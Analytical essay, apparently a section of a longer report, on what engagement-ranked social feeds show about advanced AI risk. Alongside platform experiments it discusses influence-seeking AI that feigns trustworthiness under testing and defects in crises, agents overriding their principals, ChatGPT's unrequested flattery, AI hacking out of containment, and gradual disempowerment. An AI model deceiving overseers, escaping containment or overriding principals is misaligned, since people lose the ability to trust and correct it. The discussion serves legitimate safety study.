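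A company has a financial reason to tolerate such harm only if removing it would lose the company money. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, tested this with a browser extension that hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For six weeks, the extension hid this material from a randomly chosen group of the 742 participants, removing 7% of what that group would have seen.

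Time on Facebook fell by 9.2%, and users saw 27% fewer advertisements there and 6% fewer on Twitter. They spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other sites where the extension hid nothing, so if only one platform hid toxic content, it would lose some business to its rivals. The toxicity of what users wrote also fell, by 30% in their Facebook posts and comments and by 25% on Twitter. This benefits their readers, but the platform earns little from it.

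This is the best direct evidence for an externality, though it covers desktop use by people recruited mostly through Twitter advertisements. It is unclear whether the users themselves gained. In a separate survey of 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. They seemed to want more money to read further hateful posts, which suggests they disliked such posts, but swearing did not put them off.

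### Experiments on polarisation

It is harder to show that feeds increase affective polarisation, meaning hostility towards political opponents. During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, removed reshared posts from the feeds of others, and showed a third group fewer posts from like-minded sources. None of these changes had a detectable effect on polarisation.

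*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a seven-week experiment on X in 2023 in which the change in people's opinions lasted after the algorithm was turned off. It found that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and that they kept following them afterwards. An experiment that only turns ranking off could therefore miss an effect, because it starts after the algorithm has influenced whom people follow. This explanation is limited, though, because neither affective polarisation nor users' well-being changed in either direction.

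Later experiments kept ranking but changed which posts it favoured. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a language model to find posts on X that expressed partisan hostility or contempt for democratic rules, then moved them down some users' feeds and added more of them to others'. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) compared five alternative rankers with the platforms' own. Some promoted compassionate or well-reasoned posts, and one added news from reliable sources. *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (Northwestern University, 2026) describes three feeds that William Brady and colleagues built for Bluesky, an open social network. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, one was chronological, and one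 limited the influence of extreme and very frequent posters.

| Experiment | Participants | Effect on hostility | Effect on use or enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 X users for 10 days | With fewer hostile posts, warmth towards the other party rose by 2.1 points out of 100; with more, it fell by 2.5 | No significant change in use |
| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X for six months | The gap in warmth between the user's own party and the other fell by 1.5 points | Daily time fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X |
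| Northwestern University | 2,000 Bluesky users for eight weeks | With engagement ranking, users thought people in their network were more hostile to the other party | After the election, users enjoyed Bluesky more with the feed that limited extreme posters than with engagement ranking |

On Bluesky, the engagement feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the 2024 election, and nearly 80% more after it. But the engagement feed did not significantly change what people posted, liked or shared. Ranking by engagement therefore reliably increases the outrage in a feed, but has a much smaller effect on its readers.

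Stray and colleagues describe their 1.5-point reduction in hostility between American parties as undoing two and a half years of growth, since that hostility has risen by about 0.6 points a year. The reduction could also seem trivial on a 100-point scale. They found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for opponents or support for political violence. They could change feeds only on desktop computers, and most people use social media on their phones, so a change by the platform itself might have a larger effect.

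Changing every user's feed might also change what people write. European parties said that Facebook's 2018 formula had pushed them into negative campaigning. If every feed stopped rewarding outrage, politicians and publishers would have less reason to produce it. An experiment that changes a few thousand feeds leaves those rewards in place. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings* (2025) reports a smaller-scale controlled test of this process, in which combining engagement rewards with personalised ranking made audiences more polarised.

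The engagement results are mixed evidence for the view that companies keep hostile posts only because they are profitable. On Facebook, people spent less time both when researchers hid toxic posts and when they promoted constructive ones, which fits that view. On X, however, four of the five alternative rankers appeared to increase time spent, and Piccardi and colleagues found no measurable loss of engagement. If X could have made its users less hostile without losing engagement, an externality does not explain why it hadn't. Perhaps nobody there had tried, or the company had mistakenly given replies too much weight, in which case the firm-metric gap is partly to blame.

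However, reducing hostility may worsen users' own experience, and some people apparently prefer a feed that is a little worse for everyone else. Across all five rankers, people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. The rankers that added news or posts challenging political stereotypes accounted for most of the difference.

### Company law and ownership

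Lemert (2023), in *Why Do Social Media Platforms Put Profits Before People?*, argues that corporate law requires platforms to put profit first. Most large American platforms were Delaware corporations when she wrote, and Delaware judges hold that directors must manage a company for the benefit of its shareholders. For a company that depends on advertising revenue, that becomes a duty to maximise engagement. On this argument, directors could lawfully make their product less addictive or less sensational only if they could justify any lost engagement as profitable in the long run. Lemert thinks that even Facebook's independent Oversight Board may be illegal, because directors are not allowed to hand over too much of their power.

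If she is right, blaming executives for putting profits first makes little sense, and appeals to their conscience will fail. She proposes other legal forms, such as the non-profit foundation that runs Wikipedia, or a tax on platforms modelled on the social cost of carbon.

The argument is weakest for Meta, the company it mainly concerns. Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholders' votes, so the other shareholders cannot replace him for favoring users over profit. The directors still have their legal duty, and shareholders can still sue. But Lemert acknowledges that legal scholars dispute how far judges can enforce the duty, and courts give directors wide discretion over what will be profitable in the long run. It would be hard to disprove an executive's claim that less addictive feeds would keep users, advertisers and regulators happier.

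Zuckerberg has also used his freedom. He expected Facebook's 2018 change to reduce the time people spent there, and he kept Instagram's beauty filters on grounds of free expression. Both decisions suggest that the law did not compel him to maximise engagement, even if he also had commercial motives.

Companies outside the reach of the Delaware rule have behaved in much the same way. TikTok's engineers in Beijing pursued retention and time spent. After Elon Musk bought Twitter and took it private, its formula still gave large weights to replies. Ordinary commercial pressure seems to be enough to make companies pursue engagement, though company law may make it harder for a reluctant board to change course.

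### Subscriptions and feeds without advertising

The Netflix engineer who questioned whether anyone could measure alignment also pointed out that Netflix earns money when people subscribe, not when they watch. The engineer said the company should therefore want to give people what they want, as long as their spending matches it.

In the example of the moreish feed, a platform that sells advertising does best with sessions of 15 posts, which are worth nothing to the user. A platform with a fee per visit could charge up to 5 if its posts were not moreish, but nothing if they were as moreish as the user would tolerate. Charging helps here because the reflective part of the user decides whether to pay.

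Switching to subscriptions is a promising remedy for overuse but a poor one for the other market failures. It would not help the students, because someone who would need $55 to give up TikTok while others keep it might well pay a monthly fee for it and still wish that nobody had it. Nor would it protect outsiders, since a subscriber who enjoys hostile posts pays as much as any other subscriber.

There is little evidence of how subscription feeds behave. Netflix has adjusted its training to avoid encouraging too much binge-watching, as the theory predicts. But YouTube and Meta, which sell advertising, also train their systems on surveys of what people value. Netflix also recommends films and series, while Facebook shows posts by friends and strangers, so any difference between their recommendations could have many causes.

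Bluesky lets people build feeds for one another, mostly without the pressures a large company faces. *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (2026) covers 88,302 active feeds like these. One shows only posts from people with few followers, so that a community can help newcomers find an audience. Another lets any user add a post by replying to it with a keyword. People who do not need to sell attention evidently choose a wider range of goals, but that does not show that their readers are better off.

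Brady's experiment is better evidence of how much the business model can explain. His team sold no advertising, yet their engagement feed filled with outrage. Advertising gives a company a reason to target engagement, but the effect on the feed is much the same whatever the reason.

### The sceptic's case

Sceptics can accept most of these findings and still argue that users largely get what they want. Allcott and colleagues put the cost of self-control problems at about $20 billion a year in the United States. They also cite estimates that a single platform gives its American users between $50 billion and more than $300 billion of value a year beyond what they pay. About 42% of their participants did not want to change their phone use, and only 19% thought their phones made their lives worse. Twitter's users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices to a chronological feed, and people with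 the more constructive rankers had slightly worse experiences than people with ordinary ones.

The evidence that ranking causes political harm is even weaker. Milli and colleagues note that people often reach extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from other sites rather than through recommendations. Most users see little misinformation. Large experiments have found little or no effect on polarisation, and American parties were growing more hostile to each other long before platforms began ranking feeds.

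Part of this case depends on estimates of value that the students' answers call into question. The estimates come from asking how much people would need to be paid to give up a platform while others keep it, and for students this method showed a gain of $55 where there was a loss. Nobody knows whether it makes the same error for older users, who may have less to fear from missing out. Averages can also hide serious harm to a minority, such as the 13% who lost more than 100 minutes a day to poor self-control.

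If the sceptics are right, both readings are much weaker, because each tries to explain how the harm came about. The companies' documents would still show what executives were prepared to risk, but nobody could cite feeds as proof that optimising the wrong target has already harmed people on a large scale.

Social media may also do harm for which ranking is only a small part of the cause. Much of the best evidence fits this view. The students wanted to be rid of TikTok and Instagram entirely, not just their ranking, and the people who paid for time limits were restricting whole apps. Even a chronological Instagram could make a student feel left out. This view would weaken the misalignment reading more than the explanations based on a trap or a bad habit, because a company can profit from either without any AI, while a misaligned ranking system has to cause some of the harm itself.

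The sceptic's case is strongest for adults, because nearly all of this evidence comes from adults and college students. The evidence is a poor guide to the 13-year-olds at the centre of the court cases, who may find it harder to stop scrolling and have more to lose by being left out.

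## What the case shows about risks from advanced AI

People use social media feeds in arguments about advanced AI to support at least three general hypotheses. The first is that operators often cannot get AI systems to do what they intend (A, control failure). The second is that competing operators deploy systems that harm other people, and keep them running after learning of the harm (B, tolerated harm). The third is only that strongly optimising a simple measure does damage, whoever chose the measure (C, over-optimisation).

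All of these could be true at once, but they are worrying for different reasons. Control failure would be a danger even if a company had excellent motives. Tolerated harm would continue even if engineers solved every technical problem, because the systems would be doing what their operators wanted.

### How far feeds should change someone's mind

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence supports a hypothesis. It is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. To use it, express the initial belief as odds and multiply:

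new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The table applies the rule to someone who starts with a 50% belief in control failure, or odds of 1 to 1. A ratio of 3 raises the odds to 3 to 1, or 75%, while a ratio near 1 barely changes them. All the probabilities are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

| What happened with feeds | Probability if control failure is true | Probability if it is false | Ratio | New belief in control failure |
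|---|---|---|---|---|
| They did harm by subverting their operators | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3 | 75% |
| They did harm while obeying their operators | 0.50 | 0.45 | 1.11 | 53% |
| They did little harm | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 31% |

Harm from feeds that work as their operators intended slightly raises the belief that AI is generally hard to direct, because more companies would presumably settle for crude metrics if it were. A reader who doubts this could set the probability of such harm to 0.45 whether or not AI is hard to direct, and the belief would stay at 50%.

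Nobody can be certain which row describes the real feeds. Suppose someone accepts that feeds did harm, gives the operator reading a 70% chance and gives subversion the other 30%. Their new belief is a weighted average:

(0.7 × 52.6%) + (0.3 × 75%) = 59.3%

Most of the rise from 50% to 59% comes from the possibility of subversion. The 30% probability assigned to it may be too high, since nobody has published a confirmed case of a feed manipulating its users for a later reward. Lowering it to 10% brings the average to about 55%. The table also leaves out intermediate cases, such as YouTube's period of counting views, when the software followed its formula but the company still did not get what it wanted. These cases should have a ratio between 1.11 and 3.

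The same facts can have a much larger effect on the belief that operators tolerate harm. Suppose the chance that the big platforms would learn of harm and keep their objectives is 0.60 if operators generally behave this way, and 0.15 if they don't. The likelihood ratio is 4, so under the operator reading a 50% belief rises to 80%. If feeds had instead subverted their operators, the case would be little evidence of what operators tolerate, and the belief would stay at 50%. With the same 70% credence in the operator reading, the weighted average of the two results is 71%. Someone could therefore learn much more from this case about companies than about whether AI obeys them.

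Whether the company wanted the result hardly matters to what the case shows about over-optimisation. If the likelihood ratio were 2 either way, someone who was 50% confident in that risk would become 67% confident. That may be too large an increase, because engagement ranking reliably adds outrage to feeds but has had small effects on readers' hostility in experiments.

Selection bias also weakens the case as evidence, because feeds are famous partly for going wrong, while spam filters and route planners attract few complaints. Even if only 1% of operators tolerated serious harm, a group of 200 independent operators would have an 87% chance of including at least one that did. One notorious company would therefore be weak evidence about operators in general. Feeds are stronger evidence because several of the largest platforms made similar choices, though these platforms compete, so their decisions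 were not independent.

### Smarter agents and their principals

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a future in which measurable goals gradually crowd out everything else. It contrasts persuading Bob to vote for Alice with helping Bob work out whether he should. A campaign can learn to persuade him by trial and error because it can count votes. Helping him decide requires understanding what he wants and what Alice would do, and there is no quick way to measure whether the help succeeded. Machine learning makes both tasks easier, but it helps most with goals that can be measured over a short period.

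Companies, investors and governments would use AI to pursue proxies for what they care about, such as profit or a low number of complaints about crime. This would work at first, but later a police force might find that the easiest way to reduce complaints is to suppress them. People would respond by improving the proxies and banning the worst tricks, until the arrangement became too complicated for humans to reason about. They would then leave fixing it to other systems, which would also pursue measurable goals. Eventually, millions of optimisers would work against any large attempt at reform.

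Feeds resemble the early part of this story. YouTube replaced views with watch time, then watch time with predicted ratings, and each new metric had its own faults. But staff could still understand and correct what had gone wrong. The closest parallel to the later part is the company where other teams accidentally undo a safety improvement because it lowered engagement, though those teams are made up of people rather than AI systems.

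Christiano also describes a more sudden danger. Training selects for good performance, and an influence-seeking system would have a reason to perform well because doing so earns it more responsibility. Stricter testing might only train it to look trustworthy. During a war or another crisis, many such systems could stop cooperating at the same time. Christiano writes that he does not know how often training would produce them. No feed has behaved like this, and most rankers optimize only for the next reaction.

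In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson replied that Christiano was describing an agency problem, which economists have studied at length. When a principal cannot see everything an agent knows and does, the agent can earn more than the job would otherwise pay. Suppose a shop manager would accept £40,000 for honest work, but the owner is often away and pays £45,000 so that the manager has a job worth keeping. The extra £5,000 is an agency rent. The owner may also lose something because the manager still doesn't work exactly as the owner would like.

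Hanson expects such losses to grow roughly in line with the activity. If the business becomes ten times as valuable and the losses also grow tenfold, the owner is still far better off. Hanson thought Christiano's scenario required losses that outgrow all the benefits, and he knew of nothing in the literature to support that. Economists usually model agents as perfectly rational, so in effect they have already studied extremely intelligent ones, and they typically find modest rents. Hanson doubts that a 12-year-old monarch would be worse off with more capable advisers, and he thinks people who consider AI a special case have to show why.

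The platforms' experience fits Hanson's account quite well. They gained a great deal by replacing chronological feeds with capable rankers, and the known cases in which a ranker's metric damaged the business were limited and usually correctable. But Hanson's argument concerns what a principal loses to its own agent. Someone who receives threats from strangers stirred up by a feed is not the feed's principal, so that harm is not an agency rent. Even if Hanson is completely right about control failure, his argument doesn't show that tolerated harm is rare or small.

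Hanson also thought it was too early to work on AI agency problems because no one yet knew the details. That argument is weaker now that researchers can study real systems. A comment under Hanson's essay describes a 2023 experiment by Phelps and Ranson, in which agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their principal's objectives in a simple online shopping task.

Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, found that Hanson and Christiano were partly talking past each other. Christiano told them that his scenario did not involve enormous agency rents. AI systems would earn ordinary rents and become collectively richer, which would give humans a powerful competitor. He compared this with the rise of China, which makes Americans richer in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict. People would mind having a smaller share of influence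 over the future even if their incomes rose. The main loss would come after the agents had finished the work, when they used what they had earned, and agency models do not cover that stage.

Carlier and Davidson also doubted that much can be learned from the models about agents more capable than their principals. Despite a long search and conversations with several contract theorists, they found only two papers in which the principal was the less rational party. Agency models' conclusions also depend heavily on their assumptions. Nearly all the models assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, whereas an AI accident might happen because the operator overlooked one. Carlier and Davidson asked the economist Daniel Garrett about modelling a principal who rewards an agent for reducing carbon dioxide without realising that one way to do it would kill everyone. He said such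 a model is easy to write, but its conclusion may be too obvious to interest economists.

Most of the models also assume that someone can enforce the contract. Stuart Armstrong objected to this assumption in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* (2019), using deposed rulers as examples of agency failures that economists rarely list. A monarch cannot sue advisers who have seized the throne. Carlier and Davidson agreed that the assumption might fail if AI became powerful very quickly, but thought people would stop using AI if they saw they could not enforce its contracts.

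They concluded that the existing literature provides little evidence for or against either kind of AI catastrophe, though new models could help estimate the rents that AI might earn. Harder tasks would probably raise these rents, while competition between easily copied AI agents would lower them. Feeds cannot help with the estimate because the extra revenue from a better ranker goes to the company, and the ranker keeps nothing it could spend later.

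Korinek and Balwit identify another difference from ordinary agency theory. An employer hires people who already have goals and tries to give them suitable incentives, whereas an AI developer tries to build the goals into the agent. This should make alignment easier if developers know how to build those goals in. They also point out that a capable agent is useful only if the principal gives it some freedom to act on its own judgement, and that this freedom makes misalignment dangerous. A social media feed has very little freedom of this kind.

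### Corporations as the runaway optimiser

Other writers think the dangerous optimiser already exists. In an April 2017 Vanity Fair article, Elon Musk gave the example of an AI system built to pick strawberries that could end up covering the planet in strawberry fields. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang replied that companies already behave like this (*Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, 2017, quoted in *Ted Chiang on the similarities between civilization-destroying AIs and Silicon Valley*).

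Chiang thought technology executives feared such a machine because they imagined it as being like themselves. In a passage quoted in *Corporations are robots, my friend* (2017), he wanted companies to "wake up" and see that a larger market share does not justify ignoring everything else. His comparison between companies and such a machine is close to Charlie Stross's remark that corporations are "slow AIs".

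The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander objected in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) that Chiang's comparison does not show that dangerous AI is unlikely. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, he wrote, but nobody concludes from this that the future will contain no fusion power. He is right. The comparison supports concerns about tolerated harm and over-optimisation, but it gives no reason to think control failure more or less likely. A company that pursues growth at everyone else's expense could also build an AI system that it cannot control.

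Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that institutions could go wrong without any AI system revolting. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. They also argue that these systems depend on human work and thought, so they have to keep people alive, educated and fairly cooperative. In the United States, labour receives about 60% of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy.

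If AI replaces most human work, states and companies will no longer depend on people for it. A state that raises its money by taxing AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, and companies that no longer need workers can use their profits to influence the state. States and companies that hold back from replacing people fall behind their competitors. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that humanity could permanently lose its influence even if each AI system did what its designers intended. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this.

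They write that A/B tests and recommendation algorithms have already made content more addictive, and that AI could find people's psychological weaknesses more efficiently. They also expect people who make art and news to cater increasingly to AI systems, much as they now cater to the quirks of recommendation algorithms. The European parties that became more negative after Facebook's 2018 change were adapting to an algorithm in this way.

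Feeds are reasonable evidence for one step in the argument, that AI can pursue an existing bad incentive more effectively than people could. They don't test the claim about dependence, because platforms still need people to write posts and look at advertisements. Users therefore have some leverage, since a company loses money when enough of them leave. If platforms tolerated harm while they depended on users, they would presumably tolerate more without that dependence, but nobody has observed a platform in that position.

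*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of several of the gradual scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Feeds cannot support that assumption either, because ranking posts requires far simpler technology than replacing most human workers.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, questions what it would mean for humanity to lose control of its future, since nobody chose the transition from hunting and gathering to farming, or the slavery and disease that came with it. He suggests more specific worries, such as people having unusually little power over their own lives or being unusually dissatisfied with the world. Both could happen even if AI did roughly what its users wanted, so he thinks gradual scenarios make it hard to separate technical alignment from ordinary politics.

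Garfinkel also gives a reason to worry more about harmful technology that works than about technology that fails. People tend to stop using technology that endangers them, as they would stop flying if planes crashed too often, and engineers have an incentive to fix faults. But when a product works perfectly and harms someone else, its users have no reason to give it up and its makers have no fault to repair, so the harm can last much longer. On this argument, a feed that does what its operator intends could be a more worrying precedent than one that works against that intent.

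A commenter replied that competition can also make people accept dangerous faults. During the Cold War, American officials weighed the risk of accidents against military readiness when they decided how many nuclear-armed bombers to keep in the air, and one crashed in Greenland in 1968. Garfinkel accepted that this can happen but considered weapons of mass destruction unusual because they are so valuable to their owners. His argument is therefore less reassuring about control failure if advanced AI resembles such a weapon than if it resembles an ordinary product.

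### How feeds differ from advanced AI

Companies could switch their rankers off. Facebook, Instagram and Twitter all put some users on chronological feeds for months or years, and the software did nothing to prevent it. Giving up ranking for everyone would have been expensive, but the loss would have been commercial. The case is therefore a poor guide to an AI system that runs a power grid or an army's logistics, which an operator might not be able to turn off without causing a disaster.

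Feeds also did not resist correction. When Facebook set the weight on the angry reaction to zero, the ranker did not look for another way to promote angry posts to protect its old objective. Executives and teams with engagement targets were the ones who resisted such changes. The kind of system Christiano fears would hide its behaviour from tests or try to prevent its operator from changing it. Butterick (2026) writes in *Big AI to humanity* that AI systems are already hacking their way out of the environments meant to contain them. But Butterick, a lawyer suing several AI companies, thinks fears of a rogue machine distract from realistic policy, and that an alignment failure is a more likely cause of catastrophe than a malicious AI.

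The main limit of the comparison is that feeds can do so little. A ranker can reorder posts, but it cannot spend money, write software or copy itself. Its operator could imagine most of the things it might do, though not predict their effects. A general-purpose agent has far more ways to reach a goal, including many that its operator would forbid. ChatGPT's flattery, which OpenAI had not asked for and withdrew within days, came from a much more general system than a feed. Whether rankers follow instructions or go wrong is therefore weak evidence of whether more capable systems will follow their operators' instructions or act against them.

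These differences matter much less for the tolerated harm hypothesis, because it concerns the people in charge. If anything, the companies' record looks worse because feeds are easy to correct. Meta and Google also build general-purpose AI models, under many of the same commercial pressures. In *What Everyone's Getting Wrong About AI*, an interview for Capitalisn't, Arvind Narayanan cited students' reliance on chatbots as an example of "privatized profits and externalized costs", a pattern he called very common in modern AI.

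But not every operator can be expected to behave like a social media company. *AI as Normal Technology* (Shin, 2025) summarizes an essay in which Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor contrast social media with transport. When a plane or a self-driving car crashes, investigators can usually establish whose product caused the injury, and the law makes someone pay, so companies in those industries have strong reasons to make their products safe. It is much harder to trace a teenager's depression or a bitter election to a ranking formula. Feeds are therefore a better guide to AI whose harms are slow, widespread and hard to attribute than to AI that causes obvious accidents.

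The speed of change also matters. Facebook changed its formula in 2018, and the first major trial over social media design opened in 2026. People had time to gather evidence, argue about it and go to court while the harm remained limited. Kulveit and colleagues compare this slow learning to developing antibodies, and fear that AI could change culture faster than people learn to protect themselves.

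### Institutional remedies and technical ones

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, make the fullest case for relying on institutions. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool like electricity or the internet, which can transform society while remaining under the control of people and organisations. They expect its largest effects to take decades, because companies and public bodies adopt new methods slowly. They consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent, and argue that drastic measures to control superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be normal.

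A normal technology can still cause harm. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a later explanation of the essay, gives cars and social media as examples of powerful technologies whose social effects nobody predicted. Narayanan and Kapoor's main remedy is to improve society's resilience, its ability to absorb harm and recover from it. They would protect democratic institutions, monitor risks and put many defences where people use AI rather than in the models.

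Kapoor and Narayanan restated their view with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). The three expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They still think the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects. They consider alignment one defence among many, and call resilience the most neglected. They also criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed. For example, if AI discovers drugs faster than clinical trials can test them, they want to ask how to improve the trials.

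Their position fits the operator reading, since better alignment with a company would not have protected the people outside it. But feeds are an awkward precedent for anyone who expects institutions to cope, because the courts were slow and even the largest settlement did not change the feeds' objective. This supports Kapoor and colleagues' claim that institutions need serious reform, but it also casts some doubt on how much those institutions could do in a faster crisis.

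*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) rejects the comparison with earlier inventions and calls for urgent progress on both governance and alignment. Shin reports that even some sympathetic readers, members of a discussion group for machine learning practitioners, worried that people might hand over control in small, manageable steps until they depended on AI too much to take it back. They also noted that the essay hardly discussed military AI, where secrecy and rivalry make outside control especially difficult.

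The two readings of the feed case would lead a government or a company to spend its effort differently.

| Remedy | Value on the misalignment reading | Value on the operator reading |
|---|---|---|
| Better ways to learn what people want | High, because the system pursues a poor proxy | Limited to cases where the company gains by knowing |
| Tests for strategies that nobody asked for | High, especially for systems that plan ahead | Low if the company approves of the strategy |
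| Liability, taxes and minimum standards | Moderate, since they give companies a reason to fund research | High, because they change what companies want |
| Rules that make it easier to switch to a rival | Low | Moderate, though rivals may cause the same harm |
| Independent audits and disclosure | High, because they find faults the operator missed | High, because they reveal harm the operator accepted |

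Vendrov and Nixon, early supporters of the misalignment reading, proposed machine learning methods that make better use of high-quality human feedback, and interfaces that let users express their preferences more fully. They also went beyond engineering and suggested using press coverage, regulation and people's choice of employer to give companies a reason to adopt these improvements.

Remedies aimed at the market can apply to AI as well as to feeds. Ali, in *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, notes that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control about two-thirds of the cloud computing market that AI companies rely on, and make exclusive agreements that keep competitors out. He proposes rules like those governments once applied to railways, including requirements to treat customers equally and, if necessary, to separate parts of a business. Such rules might prevent a few companies from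 setting the terms for everyone else, but they would not address the risk of a system that its own operator could not control.

There is more agreement about transparency and outside scrutiny. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025), by Kapoor and colleagues, compares the view that AI is a normal technology with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly becomes superintelligent. Both camps support transparency from developers and independent audits. The article also recommends keeping AI from controlling critical systems on its own or improving itself without monitoring. These measures make sense whether the main danger is a system that doesn't do what its operator intends or a careless company.

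Some technical remedies could worsen harm that operators tolerate. If engineers found a reliable way to make an AI system follow its operator's wishes exactly, a hospital could trust it with far more work, but a company that wanted to keep teenagers scrolling could also do so with fewer mistakes. The advance would reduce the danger of systems departing from their operators' wishes, but it would increase the danger from operators who accept harm, unless laws or social pressure also changed what those operators wanted.

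How much power an auditor needs also depends on which reading is right. A company that has misjudged its own system should welcome a report that shows the fault, and will probably fix it voluntarily. The same report won't change the mind of a company that has already decided to accept the harm. The auditor in Meta's settlement can only make recommendations, which would be enough for the first company but not the second.
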